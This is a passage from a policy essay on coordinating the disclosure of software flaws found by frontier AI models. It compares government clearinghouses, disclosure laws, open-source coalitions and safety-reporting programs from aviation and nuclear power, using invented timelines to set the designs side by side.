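Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, is more hopeful. She thinks a clearinghouse that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she points out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its own participants, and that researchers elsewhere will keep reporting to maintainers directly. She thinks getting federal agencies to coordinate their own scans would be a more realistic gain.

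Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, doubts that validation is still a big problem, since companies have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. Anthropic's results support his view, since 94% of its reviewed candidates proved real, but curl's experience with unreviewed reports does not. He thinks the government would be more useful telling people about flaws and what they can do about them.

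Moussouris also says CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts to run a program of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute answered that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports before CERT/CC gets them. That would help with sorting, but coordinators would still have to find the right person at each vendor and get several companies to agree on a date.

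Moussouris argues that the Treasury has no experience coordinating disclosures and no relationships with researchers and maintainers, who have worked with CERT/CC for decades. CISA's fact sheet partly answers this by saying that CISA helps run the clearinghouse. Supporters of the arrangement can point out that large banks were among the first to use Mythos, which gives the Treasury some useful contacts. Those contacts don't help a volunteer maintainer in another country who gets an email about a critical flaw and has to decide whether to trust the sender.

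A central store of unfixed flaws is also a target. Suppose 1,000 software projects each hold details of five unfixed flaws, and each project has a 1% chance of a break-in this year. On average, thieves would get 50 flaws, five at a time. If Gold Eagle holds copies of all 5,000 and has the same 1% chance, the average doubles to 100, and a single break-in could expose every flaw. Thieves would also try much harder to get into Gold Eagle than into any one project.

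Officials said in July that they were still building a way to distribute findings without leaks. Moussouris is skeptical in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, noting that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud services sat in a public GitHub repository for six months. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that bank regulators defended their security practices before a House committee on December 1, after someone breached a Treasury system. There is no public evidence that the breach affected Gold Eagle, but it will make companies more cautious about what they send to the Treasury.

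Gold Eagle is also supposed to decide which flaws people should fix first. Nick Andersen, now CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". Moussouris objects that no central body can set one order of repairs that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Gold Eagle could avoid much of this problem by publishing the facts operators need, such as whether attackers are using a flaw and which settings expose it, and letting operators set their own order.

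### The NSA's conflict of interest

The NSA helps protect American computers and also breaks into foreign ones, which is easier when flaws remain unfixed. The executive order required the Treasury to consult the NSA, among other agencies, about the clearinghouse. It also put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", the models that the voluntary 30-day government review covers.

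US agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for spying, police work or attack. The "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the outcome. The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017.

An agency that discovers a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object. If they can't agree, a board of ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. The members include the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the CIA.

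The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch if the vendor wrote one. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, and considers how companies and allied governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should normally tell the vendor within seven business days. Otherwise, the board reviews the flaw again the next year. Agreements with foreign governments or private contractors can keep a flaw out of the ordinary procedure.

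Outsiders know little about the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which the board had first considered in earlier years. It did not say how many the government kept secret.

If a lab reports the encryption library's flaw to Gold Eagle and the maintainers on the same day, the NSA gains little by arguing for secrecy, because the maintainers will publish a patch anyway. The agency could still use the flaw until the embargo ends. The order also directs Gold Eagle to find flaws itself, and the conflict of interest is sharper for these. Under the most natural reading of the charter, they are the government's own discoveries, so an agency could propose keeping one secret. Neither the order nor the launch announcement rules this out or bars intelligence staff from seeing companies' reports.

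The government could remove most of the doubt by requiring that every flaw Gold Eagle receives or finds go to the vendor. CISA set a precedent in 2020, when it ordered federal agencies to accept reports of flaws in their own systems and promised not to submit flaws it handled under that order to the equities process. A rule would also be practical, because a board that released 39 flaws in a year could hardly debate thousands of them.

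Keeping flaws secret is also becoming riskier. When RAND estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of secretly held flaws within a year, a yearly review was reasonable. At the rough rediscovery rate of 0.003 a day suggested by Anthropic's ledger, somebody else has a 67% chance of finding a given flaw within a year. To keep the risk between reviews at 5.7%, the board would have to check each flaw about every 20 days. Intelligence agencies can reply that some flaws are much harder to find than average, and that foreign governments keep theirs secret too. But an embargo depends on companies trusting the people they tell, and if the NSA used a reported flaw even once, companies could stop reporting to Gold Eagle.

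Anthropic has further reasons to be careful. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Record reported that the administration also forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline in June over security concerns, then relaxed the order weeks later.

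By July, officials were planning to use Mythos in Gold Eagle. These disputes give a lab reason to wonder how officials would treat a report that embarrassed them, though the disputes weren't about how Anthropic reports flaws. The government is also relying on a model from Anthropic after describing the company's influence over its own models in court as a security risk.

### Where the law requires a report

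China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on September 1, 2021. Companies that supply software or hardware there must report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The ministry's platform passes the report to the national response team and a center run by the police ministry. The rules also forbid people who find flaws to share them before publication with any foreign organization or person except the product's supplier.

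China's reporting duty covers flaws that nobody has exploited or fixed, so the state can learn of many that are still useful for attacks. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* linked a rise in the use of zero-days by China-based attackers to the first full year of the rules. The timing fits, but it doesn't show that any particular attack used a flaw from a compulsory report.

The Chinese government soon showed that it took the duty seriously. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j logging component, to the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry said it learned of the flaw from another organization on December 9, the day an exploit became public. Chinese newspapers reported on December 22 that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares threat information. The company said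 it had not realized at first how serious the flaw was.

Alibaba may not have broken the rules, because the duty to report within two days falls on a product's supplier, and volunteers at Apache wrote Log4j. Chen followed the standards of coordinated disclosure by telling the maintainers first. But after the suspension, a Chinese company in the same position has good reason to tell the ministry as well.

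The EU's duty is narrower. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer to report a flaw in its product once it has reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it. After learning of the attacks, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The notices go at the same time to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

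The national team normally forwards the notice to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is on sale. It can delay this for security reasons, for example when the flaw is under an embargo. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act in 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that the notices would give dozens of agencies a running list of unfixed flaws, which governments could misuse or thieves could steal. Limiting the notices to flaws that attackers already exploit partly answers that objection. But the attackers may be one small group, and a leak would reveal the flaw to others.

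### One embargo under several laws

These duties can conflict with a global embargo, as an example with invented companies and dates shows. The lab reports the flaw in the encryption library on March 1, 2027, with a limit of 30 days, or seven if attackers are using the flaw, as in Anthropic's new policy.

| Date (2027) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The lab tells the maintainers, with publication set for March 31 |
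| March 15 | The maintainers have a patch and tell the distributors and device makers, including one in Shenzhen and one in Munich |
| March 17 | The Shenzhen company's report to the Chinese ministry is due |
| March 20, 9 a.m. | The Munich company finds that intruders have used the flaw against a customer, and tells the lab |
| March 21, 9 a.m. | The Munich company's early warning to the German response team and ENISA is due |
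| March 23, 9 a.m. | Its fuller notice is due |
| March 27 | The lab's seven-day limit runs out, and it publishes |
| March 31 | The original date |

Chinese officials learn of the flaw ten days before the public, and European officials at least four days before. The US government gets no advance notice unless someone reports the flaw voluntarily, even though the lab is American. The Munich company had promised the other vendors it would keep the flaw secret, but the law requires it to report. Embargo terms should therefore allow legally required reports and ask anyone who makes one to tell the rest of the group.

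The European notices add little to the risk of a leak if the embargo ends soon. If the German team forwards the fuller notice to the other 26 national teams on March 23, then 28 bodies, including ENISA, will know about the flaw for four days before publication. At the leak rate in the earlier survival model, 0.05% a day for each party, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in that time is about 5%. Manion's experience suggests that the risk with government response teams is lower. The German team could reduce it further by agreeing to wait before forwarding the notice.

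The Chinese rule is harder to plan around. The maintainers could have delayed notice, as CERT/CC suggests, and told the Shenzhen company on March 29, so that its report was due on the original publication date. But the company would then have had two days instead of 16 to prepare its patch. If many vendors delayed notice to every Chinese supplier, Chinese companies would also have less reason to do as Chen did and report their own discoveries to foreign maintainers.

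### Strain on the CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database

When an embargo ends, operators in every country depend on two public services that the US government pays for. The CVE list gives each flaw its number. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. This work is known as enrichment. A bank's scanning software compares the product list with the programs on its servers. If the product list for the encryption library's flaw is missing, the scanner may report that the bank has nothing to fix.

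Enrichment has not kept up with the number of published flaws. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry and gave priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and to flaws in software that federal agencies run or other critical software. It enriched a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, but more than 100,000 flaws had been published by mid-November 2026.

The security company Sonatype examined 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed in 2025 and found that 64% lacked severity scores, according to ITPro's *Security experts claim the CVE Program isn’t up to scratch anymore*. Sonatype sells tools for managing open-source software, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI tools are flooding the CVE catalog with new entries and lowering the quality of its data, which banks rely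 on for defense and compliance.

CISA ended its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on September 28, after directing agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk (Kovacs 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). This makes sense for federal agencies, which have staff to judge risk, but a small town's IT manager who used the bulletin to keep up with new flaws now needs another source.

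The CVE program's funding has also been uncertain. In April 2025 MITRE, which runs the list, warned that its federal contract was about to lapse. CISA extended the contract within hours, after an outcry from security professionals. That September, Andersen's *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* argued that CISA should lead the program because it had sponsored it for more than a decade. Yet no law gives the agency that job. Moira Bergen, a Democratic staff member on the House Homeland Security Committee, said CISA was authorized to run the program but "not specifically tasked with doing it", which made it harder for Congress to hold anyone accountable.

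Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) describes a June proposal to amend the annual defense bill. The amendment would place the CVE program within CISA, make enrichment part of its mission and require a joint modernization plan from CISA and NIST. A 15-member board would set policy. CISA, NIST and the top-level bodies that assign CVE numbers would have permanent seats, and rotating seats would go to members from industry, universities, the research community and foreign governments.

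DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that officials warned against rules that could keep the program from adapting. They have a point, because a definition of "vulnerability" or a list of required fields fixed by statute in 2026 could be out of date in two years. The amendment avoids most of that problem by giving the policy decisions to a board. In the same month, NIST asked the public how to modernize its own database for AI.

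The amendment would give foreign governments a voice, but CISA would stay in charge. Europe has prepared in case American funding fails. ENISA opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, and in April 2026 it was seeking top-level status in the CVE program. Hans de Vries, the EU's cybersecurity chief, told a conference in San Francisco in 2026 that Europe wanted to help modernize the program. A second database is a useful backup as long as both use the same number for each flaw. Heartbleed had two numbers for a time within a single catalog. If Europe and the United States numbered flaws separately, vendors in a multinational embargo could face the same confusion with every flaw.

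## Choosing who should run the coordination

Someone has to decide whom to tell about a flaw in a shared component, settle arguments about dates and find help for the maintainers. So far the job has gone to whoever was already involved with the flaw. For the first 11 days, Google chose who heard about Heartbleed. Intel did much of the choosing for Spectre, and PHP's small security team ran the response to PHP2Shell while also writing the fix. Companies and governments are now trying to assign the job in advance, and they have five main designs to choose from.

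### Five designs

In a consortium led by one lab, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the lab supplies the model, the money and the rules, and can start without anyone else's agreement. This design works best while the lab's model can find flaws that no other model can, because the lab can then give defenders a head start. Its main weakness is that one competitor decides which of the others get an early warning. Rival labs have little reason to send their own findings to such a group.

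An open-source foundation can instead lead a coalition of labs, cloud companies and banks. Maintainers often know the foundation already, and a lab can join without putting a competitor in charge. But the coalition depends on its members' contributions, and the companies that fund it may expect early access in return. It also has no power over companies that don't join.

A neutral coordinator like CERT/CC suits flaws that involve many vendors who distrust one another, because it sells no software and has no customers to favor. CERT/CC has also kept secrets well, according to Art Manion's testimony. Such a coordinator can pass on reports and propose disclosure dates, but it has few analysts, doesn't write patches, and can't require anyone to respond.

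A government clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle is most useful once a patch exists, because officials can warn hospitals that aren't on any vendor's list and order federal agencies to install the fix. However, it belongs to the same government as the NSA, which gives foreign maintainers and labs a reason to withhold information.

The last design is a regulated body with mandatory reporting. A law would require labs to report any serious flaw they find in a shared component within a fixed time, and a body answering to a regulator would run the response. China and the EU require suppliers to report flaws in their own products, whereas a lab usually finds flaws in other people's code. Mandatory reporting would cover labs that would rather stay silent. But it may also lead labs to look for flaws less, and legislators could take years to agree on the rules.

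The planned AI-ISAC would pass warnings between industries. It could support any of these designs but would not replace them.

### The open-source coalitions of 2026

By summer 2026 the largest open-source projects could not keep up with the security reports they received. OpenSSL's security inbox had grown from about nine reports and inquiries a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Banks with access to frontier models told the software company Chainguard that they were finding flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

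Companies and foundations started at least five coalitions between May and July. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, backed by $5 billion, to repair the package versions that Red Hat's business customers run. Chainguard launched Athena, and NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance. FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector, formed the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, and the Linux Foundation itself started Akrites.

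Akrites comes closest to the foundation-led design. Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on June 25 with 19 founding backers. They include the frontier labs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the telecom companies Ericsson and Vodafone, and the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language. Anthropic left OpenAI out of Glasswing's launch, but both companies back Akrites.

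*Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member of Akrites must donate one to ten engineers and pay a fee in one of three tiers. The 19 founders would therefore supply between 19 and 190 engineers. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, provides the seed money. The engineers staff a shared response team that takes in reports, removes duplicates, helps write fixes and sends the fixes to the original project. A maintainer should then deal with one team instead of a dozen companies.

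Christopher Robinson, who was at Red Hat during the Spectre embargo and is now chief technology officer of Akrites, said in August that Akrites had already received thousands of reports. He estimated that 30% were duplicates. The team was building its platform on VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling software, and adding AI models to spot duplicates and draft patches. Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September, after members had tried to break into it. Akrites also plans to release the platform for anyone to use.

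In the open letter *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' founders promise to measure success by how many systems install a patch rather than by how many patches are released. Few other programs do this, and Anthropic's tally ends when the original project fixes the flaw. Deployment is much harder to measure because nobody can count the routers and infusion pumps that contain a copied library.

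Some maintainers distrust the plan. Akrites says it will act as "maintainer of last resort" when a critical package has no active maintainer. On the Openwall list, the developer Eli Schwartz claimed that members could pay their dues in AI computing credits, and that Akrites would take over projects that didn't fix flaws fast enough (quoted in Perez, 2026). Schwartz wanted the companies to pay the volunteers they had relied on for 20 years.

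David Wheeler, who works on open-source security at the Linux Foundation, replied that the provision applies only where no maintainer is active. Shepherd (2026) answered that an absent maintainer still holds the copyright. A license may let anyone publish a changed copy without letting them use the project's name. Wheeler's correction addresses the charge of hostile takeovers, but Shepherd's point is still valid. Akrites could avoid the problem by publishing its version under a different name, though operators would then have to hear about it and switch.

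### A coalition run by a vendor

Athena is less than two weeks older than Akrites and is led by a company, Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open-source software. Its founders also include Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker, JPMorganChase and the bank BNY. According to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026), Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said at launch that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Athena's disclosures began in September.

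Chainguard's *Athena* describes a process in which members submit findings through an encrypted portal, and Chainguard removes duplicates and traces when each flaw entered the code. Chainguard then builds a private repaired version, which members can use for 30 days before disclosure. Meanwhile, security and network companies receive enough detail to block attacks on unpatched systems. This could help a rural water plant with no security staff, because the companies that handle its traffic would block the attacks and the plant would have nothing to install.

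The arrangement is troubling in two ways. First, disclosure to the original project comes last in Chainguard's list of steps, after the fix exists and the blocks are in place. Google followed much the same order with Heartbleed. Second, early access creates a leak risk. Chainguard lists 28 members. If each has the same invented 0.05% daily chance of leaking as in the earlier survival model, the chance that at least one leaks within 30 days is 34%.

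The PHP2Shell dispute shows how commercial interests can conflict with an embargo. Chainguard, which had the PHP patch early because it was a distributor, shipped software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on October 21, more than six hours before the agreed release. According to Moussouris, Lorenc said he released it early because exploits were circulating, and he stood by the decision but apologized for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers. The PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit.

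Both sides had reasonable arguments. Waiting was risky because Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier. But Chainguard's customers were protected hours before everyone else, and Chainguard, which benefited from this, was also judging whether the embargo still held.

The Athena and Akrites coalitions overlap, as SecurityWeek noted when Akrites launched. Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both. If a flaw is in a project's latest version, Athena hands its fix to Akrites, so maintainers shouldn't get a second report. Chainguard runs the disclosure itself when only older versions are vulnerable.

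### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken their approach clearance as permission to descend. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

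The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US flying, opened a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licenses. So the next year the FAA moved the program to NASA, which has no power over pilots, and it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes or notices an error can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter with questions. They then cut the reporter's name off the form and return that strip as proof of filing. If the report arrives within ten days and the error was inadvertent, the FAA normally imposes no penalty, although it can still record a violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA publishes the reports without names and warns airlines and the FAA about urgent hazards.

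People have filed about two million reports, which is good evidence that the promise of immunity works. It is much harder to say how many crashes the reports prevented, because the FAA also began requiring ground-proximity alarms in cockpits after the 1974 crash.

NASA's system collects reports of individuals' errors. Airlines share company data through a separate program that the FAA started in 2007. MITRE, which also maintains the CVE list, runs it. Dozens of competing airlines send it flight records and safety reports. MITRE looks for patterns across all of them, and airlines can compare themselves with the average without seeing a competitor's figures. The airlines have agreed to use the data only for safety, and the FAA has agreed not to use it for punishment.

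### Why nuclear operators let rivals inspect them

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, also followed a warning that never reached the operators. A valve stuck open, and they misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. Part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the water before they worked out what was wrong.

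The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant. The team watches the crews work, writes up weaknesses and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the other companies' chief executives, which puts peer pressure on poor performers.

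The utilities had strong reasons to take part. Under a federal law on nuclear liability, an accident at one plant can cost every other operator more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also bases premiums partly on INPO's grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, backs up INPO.

INPO needed that regulator. For years, INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In March 1987, the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of INPO, argues that peer pressure worked because the regulator was there to back it up.

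The nuclear case is less encouraging for AI than it first looks. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies, so a company that admitted a weakness didn't lose customers to a neighboring one, as an AI firm might. INPO's secrecy would also be a problem, since outsiders can't check its grades.

### Which conditions frontier AI has

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
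| A regulator behind the exchange | The FAA can suspend licenses and ground aircraft | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant | No standing rule for a lab that sits on a flaw in someone else's software |
| Shared liability | Weak, since each airline pays for its own crashes | Strong, through joint liability and mutual insurance | None |
| Immunity for reporters | Strong for inadvertent errors | Grades stay confidential | Partial and temporary, under the 2015 information-sharing Act |

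Officials do have some power over labs, as when they made Anthropic take two models offline in June. But that order was about the security of the models, so a lab couldn't use it to predict what would happen if it kept a flaw from its rivals.

The biggest gap is that labs don't share liability. If a lab delays reporting a flaw in an encryption library and criminals find it in the meantime, hospitals pay for the damage and the lab doesn't. Labs could create a small version of the nuclear industry's arrangement by contract. Each would pay into a fund for emergency repairs, and a lab that delayed a report would pay more the following year, as a badly run nuclear plant pays more for insurance.

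Immunity is the easiest condition to meet, and aviation is a good model for it. A lab that reports late by mistake could avoid a penalty by coming forward itself, but deliberate delay would still be punishable. Legislators could also follow the FAA in having an agency without enforcement powers receive the reports. This is a reason not to put a clearinghouse in the Treasury, which also houses a bank supervisor.

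Frontier AI does have one advantage, because there are so few leading labs that a lab that reported nothing would stand out. But NASA can publish its reports quickly because a pilot's account of a confusing clearance is no use to a criminal, whereas a flaw has to stay secret until a patch exists.

### One flaw, two labs and 30 days

An invented case shows how the designs differ. Lab A confirms a critical flaw in a common encryption library on day 1. Its rival, lab B, confirms the same flaw on day 3. Only one maintainer, a volunteer, understands that part of the code. Lab C is about to release an open-weight model. On day 28, a date nobody in the case knows in advance, someone will use that model to find the flaw and start attacking.

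The maintainer needs 12 days to write and test the fix alone, or six with the help of a full-time engineer. A second report that nobody has matched to the first takes the maintainer two more days. Distributors then need seven days to prepare their packages, and everyone publishes when the packages are ready.

Lab A's consortium does not include lab B. The foundation coalition includes both labs, takes a day to check a report and supplies an engineer. The coordinator and the clearinghouse each take three days to open a case, but only the clearinghouse can lend an engineer. The regulator requires labs to report within 24 hours and to pay for an engineer.

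| Design | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 14 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-lab consortium | Lab A, its partners and the maintainer know | Lab B finds the flaw and sends the maintainer a second report | The maintainer is a day from finishing; distributors outside the consortium know nothing | Public since day 22 |
| Foundation coalition | Lab A and the response team know | The maintainer has known since day 2; the team matches lab B's report | Distributors have had the fix since day 8 | Public since day 15 |
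| Neutral coordinator | Lab A knows; its report is in the queue | Lab B's report joins the queue; neither lab knows about the other | Both labs, the coordinator and the maintainer know; the fix is two days away | Public since day 23 |
| Government clearinghouse | Lab A and officials know | Software matches lab B's report; the maintainer hears on day 4 | Distributors have had the fix since day 10 | Public since day 17; federal agencies are under orders to patch |
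| Regulated body | Only lab A knows | The regulator and maintainer have known since day 2; lab B must report by day 4 | Distributors have had the fix since day 8 | Public since day 15; lab C's model is on hold if the law covers lab C |

All five designs release the patch before day 28, but some release it earlier than others. If someone had used lab C's model to find the flaw on day 18, the patch would already have been public under every design except the consortium and the coordinator.

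Paying an engineer to help the maintainer changes the publication date more than the choice of organization to run the case. All five designs would publish between day 15 and day 17 with an engineer and between day 21 and day 23 without one, so the engineer saves six days, while the choice of organization changes the date by two days at most. These numbers are invented, but the organization would matter more than the engineer only if it were very slow to act. A clearinghouse could be that slow if, for example, the maintainer lived abroad and took a week to decide whether an email from the US government was genuine.

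The choice of organization matters more for who gets a head start. Under the consortium, lab A's partners could start protecting their servers on day 1, while other cloud companies would wait three weeks. Under the clearinghouse, intelligence officials might know about an unfixed flaw for 16 days. Of the five, only the regulator could do anything about lab C. It could test lab C's unreleased model on code with known unfixed flaws and delay the release if the model found them, without having to tell lab C what the flaws were.

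PHP2Shell was a real case with many of the same features. Calif reported the first flaw on August 11 through an OpenAI program, 13 days before Wiz did. OpenAI sent its own report of the same underlying fault on September 18. Lorenc told The Register that his team found the flaws in one night with a frontier model after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands", Moussouris writes. PHP released the patches 71 days after Calif's report.

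The delay dated back to 2024, when an outside audit found one of the flaws. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation that the security team worked by consensus and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". Each possible fix risked breaking existing programs or creating a new weakness. The few developers who knew the code well enough were busy, and nobody then knew how to exploit the flaw, so the work stalled repeatedly.

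An engineer would have helped, but PHP also needed someone to choose between imperfect fixes. A coalition's response team could offer to make such choices when maintainers ask. Maintainers may prefer that to an outsider taking over, and they would keep the final say.

### Choices every design has to make

**Membership** is the first source of complaints. Akrites invites organizations that contribute engineers or money. That's a fair way to share the cost, but a small cloud company like Joyent, which scrambled after Spectre, may have neither to spare. Any group could add a free category for companies that ship their own fixes and can keep a secret. The group should decide applications before an emergency, because a month-long appeal can't help a company excluded from a 14-day embargo. A panel with no competitors on it should hear appeals, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

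No organization can run a full response to every report, so the coordinator needs a trigger, a rule for when to start one. If one in a hundred of Anthropic's 5,087 reports needed a coordinated response, that would be about 50 cases in seven months, or nearly two a week from one lab. A sensible trigger might require a working exploit and a component that several vendors ship. A second party finding the same flaw should also trigger a response, which in the invented case would have happened on day 3.

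The same rules should define what ends an embargo. Chainguard and the PHP Foundation disagreed about whether attempted attacks were enough or a working exploit had to be public. A group can settle that in advance and give one person the power to declare the embargo over. Otherwise, each vendor can apply whichever standard lets it ship first.

Conflicts of interest are unavoidable, since the people who know most about a component usually work for companies that sell it. The organization can still bar employees from deciding when their company's competitors learn of a flaw, and bar members from selling early access to a fix they received in confidence. Athena's 30-day period would be easier to defend if the original project received the fix on the same day as the members.

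**Money for maintainers** has grown, though from a low base. In March, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and their subsidiaries GitHub and Google DeepMind gave $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). That is about $2,500 for each of Anthropic's reports alone, enough to pay a senior engineer for two or three days. Alpha-Omega, which manages the money with OpenSSF, gave the PHP Foundation a grant for a new security team (PHP Foundation, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that after PHP2Shell, the PHP Foundation asked the companies that run on PHP to fund its security work.

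One-off grants suit this work poorly because a maintainer can't leave a day job for temporary funding. Charging each lab a fixed fee for every serious report would work better, since the money would grow with the workload and labs would have a reason to remove duplicates before sending reports. The fee would have to be small enough that labs didn't prefer to keep flaws to themselves, and independent researchers should not pay it.

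**Publishing a report afterwards** lets outsiders judge whether the organization did its job. PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), which appeared on the day of the patches, described the foundation's own failures since 2024 and named the companies that had broken secrecy. By contrast, Google never told OpenSSL which companies it had warned about Heartbleed. Once the main vendors have patched, a standard report could list who learned of the flaw, when and why. Participants would agree to this when they accept the embargo. Making the list public should also discourage whoever runs the case from favoring friends.

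National borders limit all five designs. Nuclear operators dealt with this problem after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It opened in 1989 with members on both sides of the Cold War, and it sends review teams to plants around the world. No international regulator backs it, so it can't force a bad operator to change, but operators in hostile states did let one another into their plants.

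A similar body for software flaws would have to deal with laws that nuclear operators didn't face. A Chinese vendor that received a report would have two days to pass it to its government. If lab C were Chinese, no American regulator could hold back its model, and the lab couldn't withdraw the model after release because anyone could download it. A shared body could still collect release dates from willing labs, so maintainers would know how long they had.
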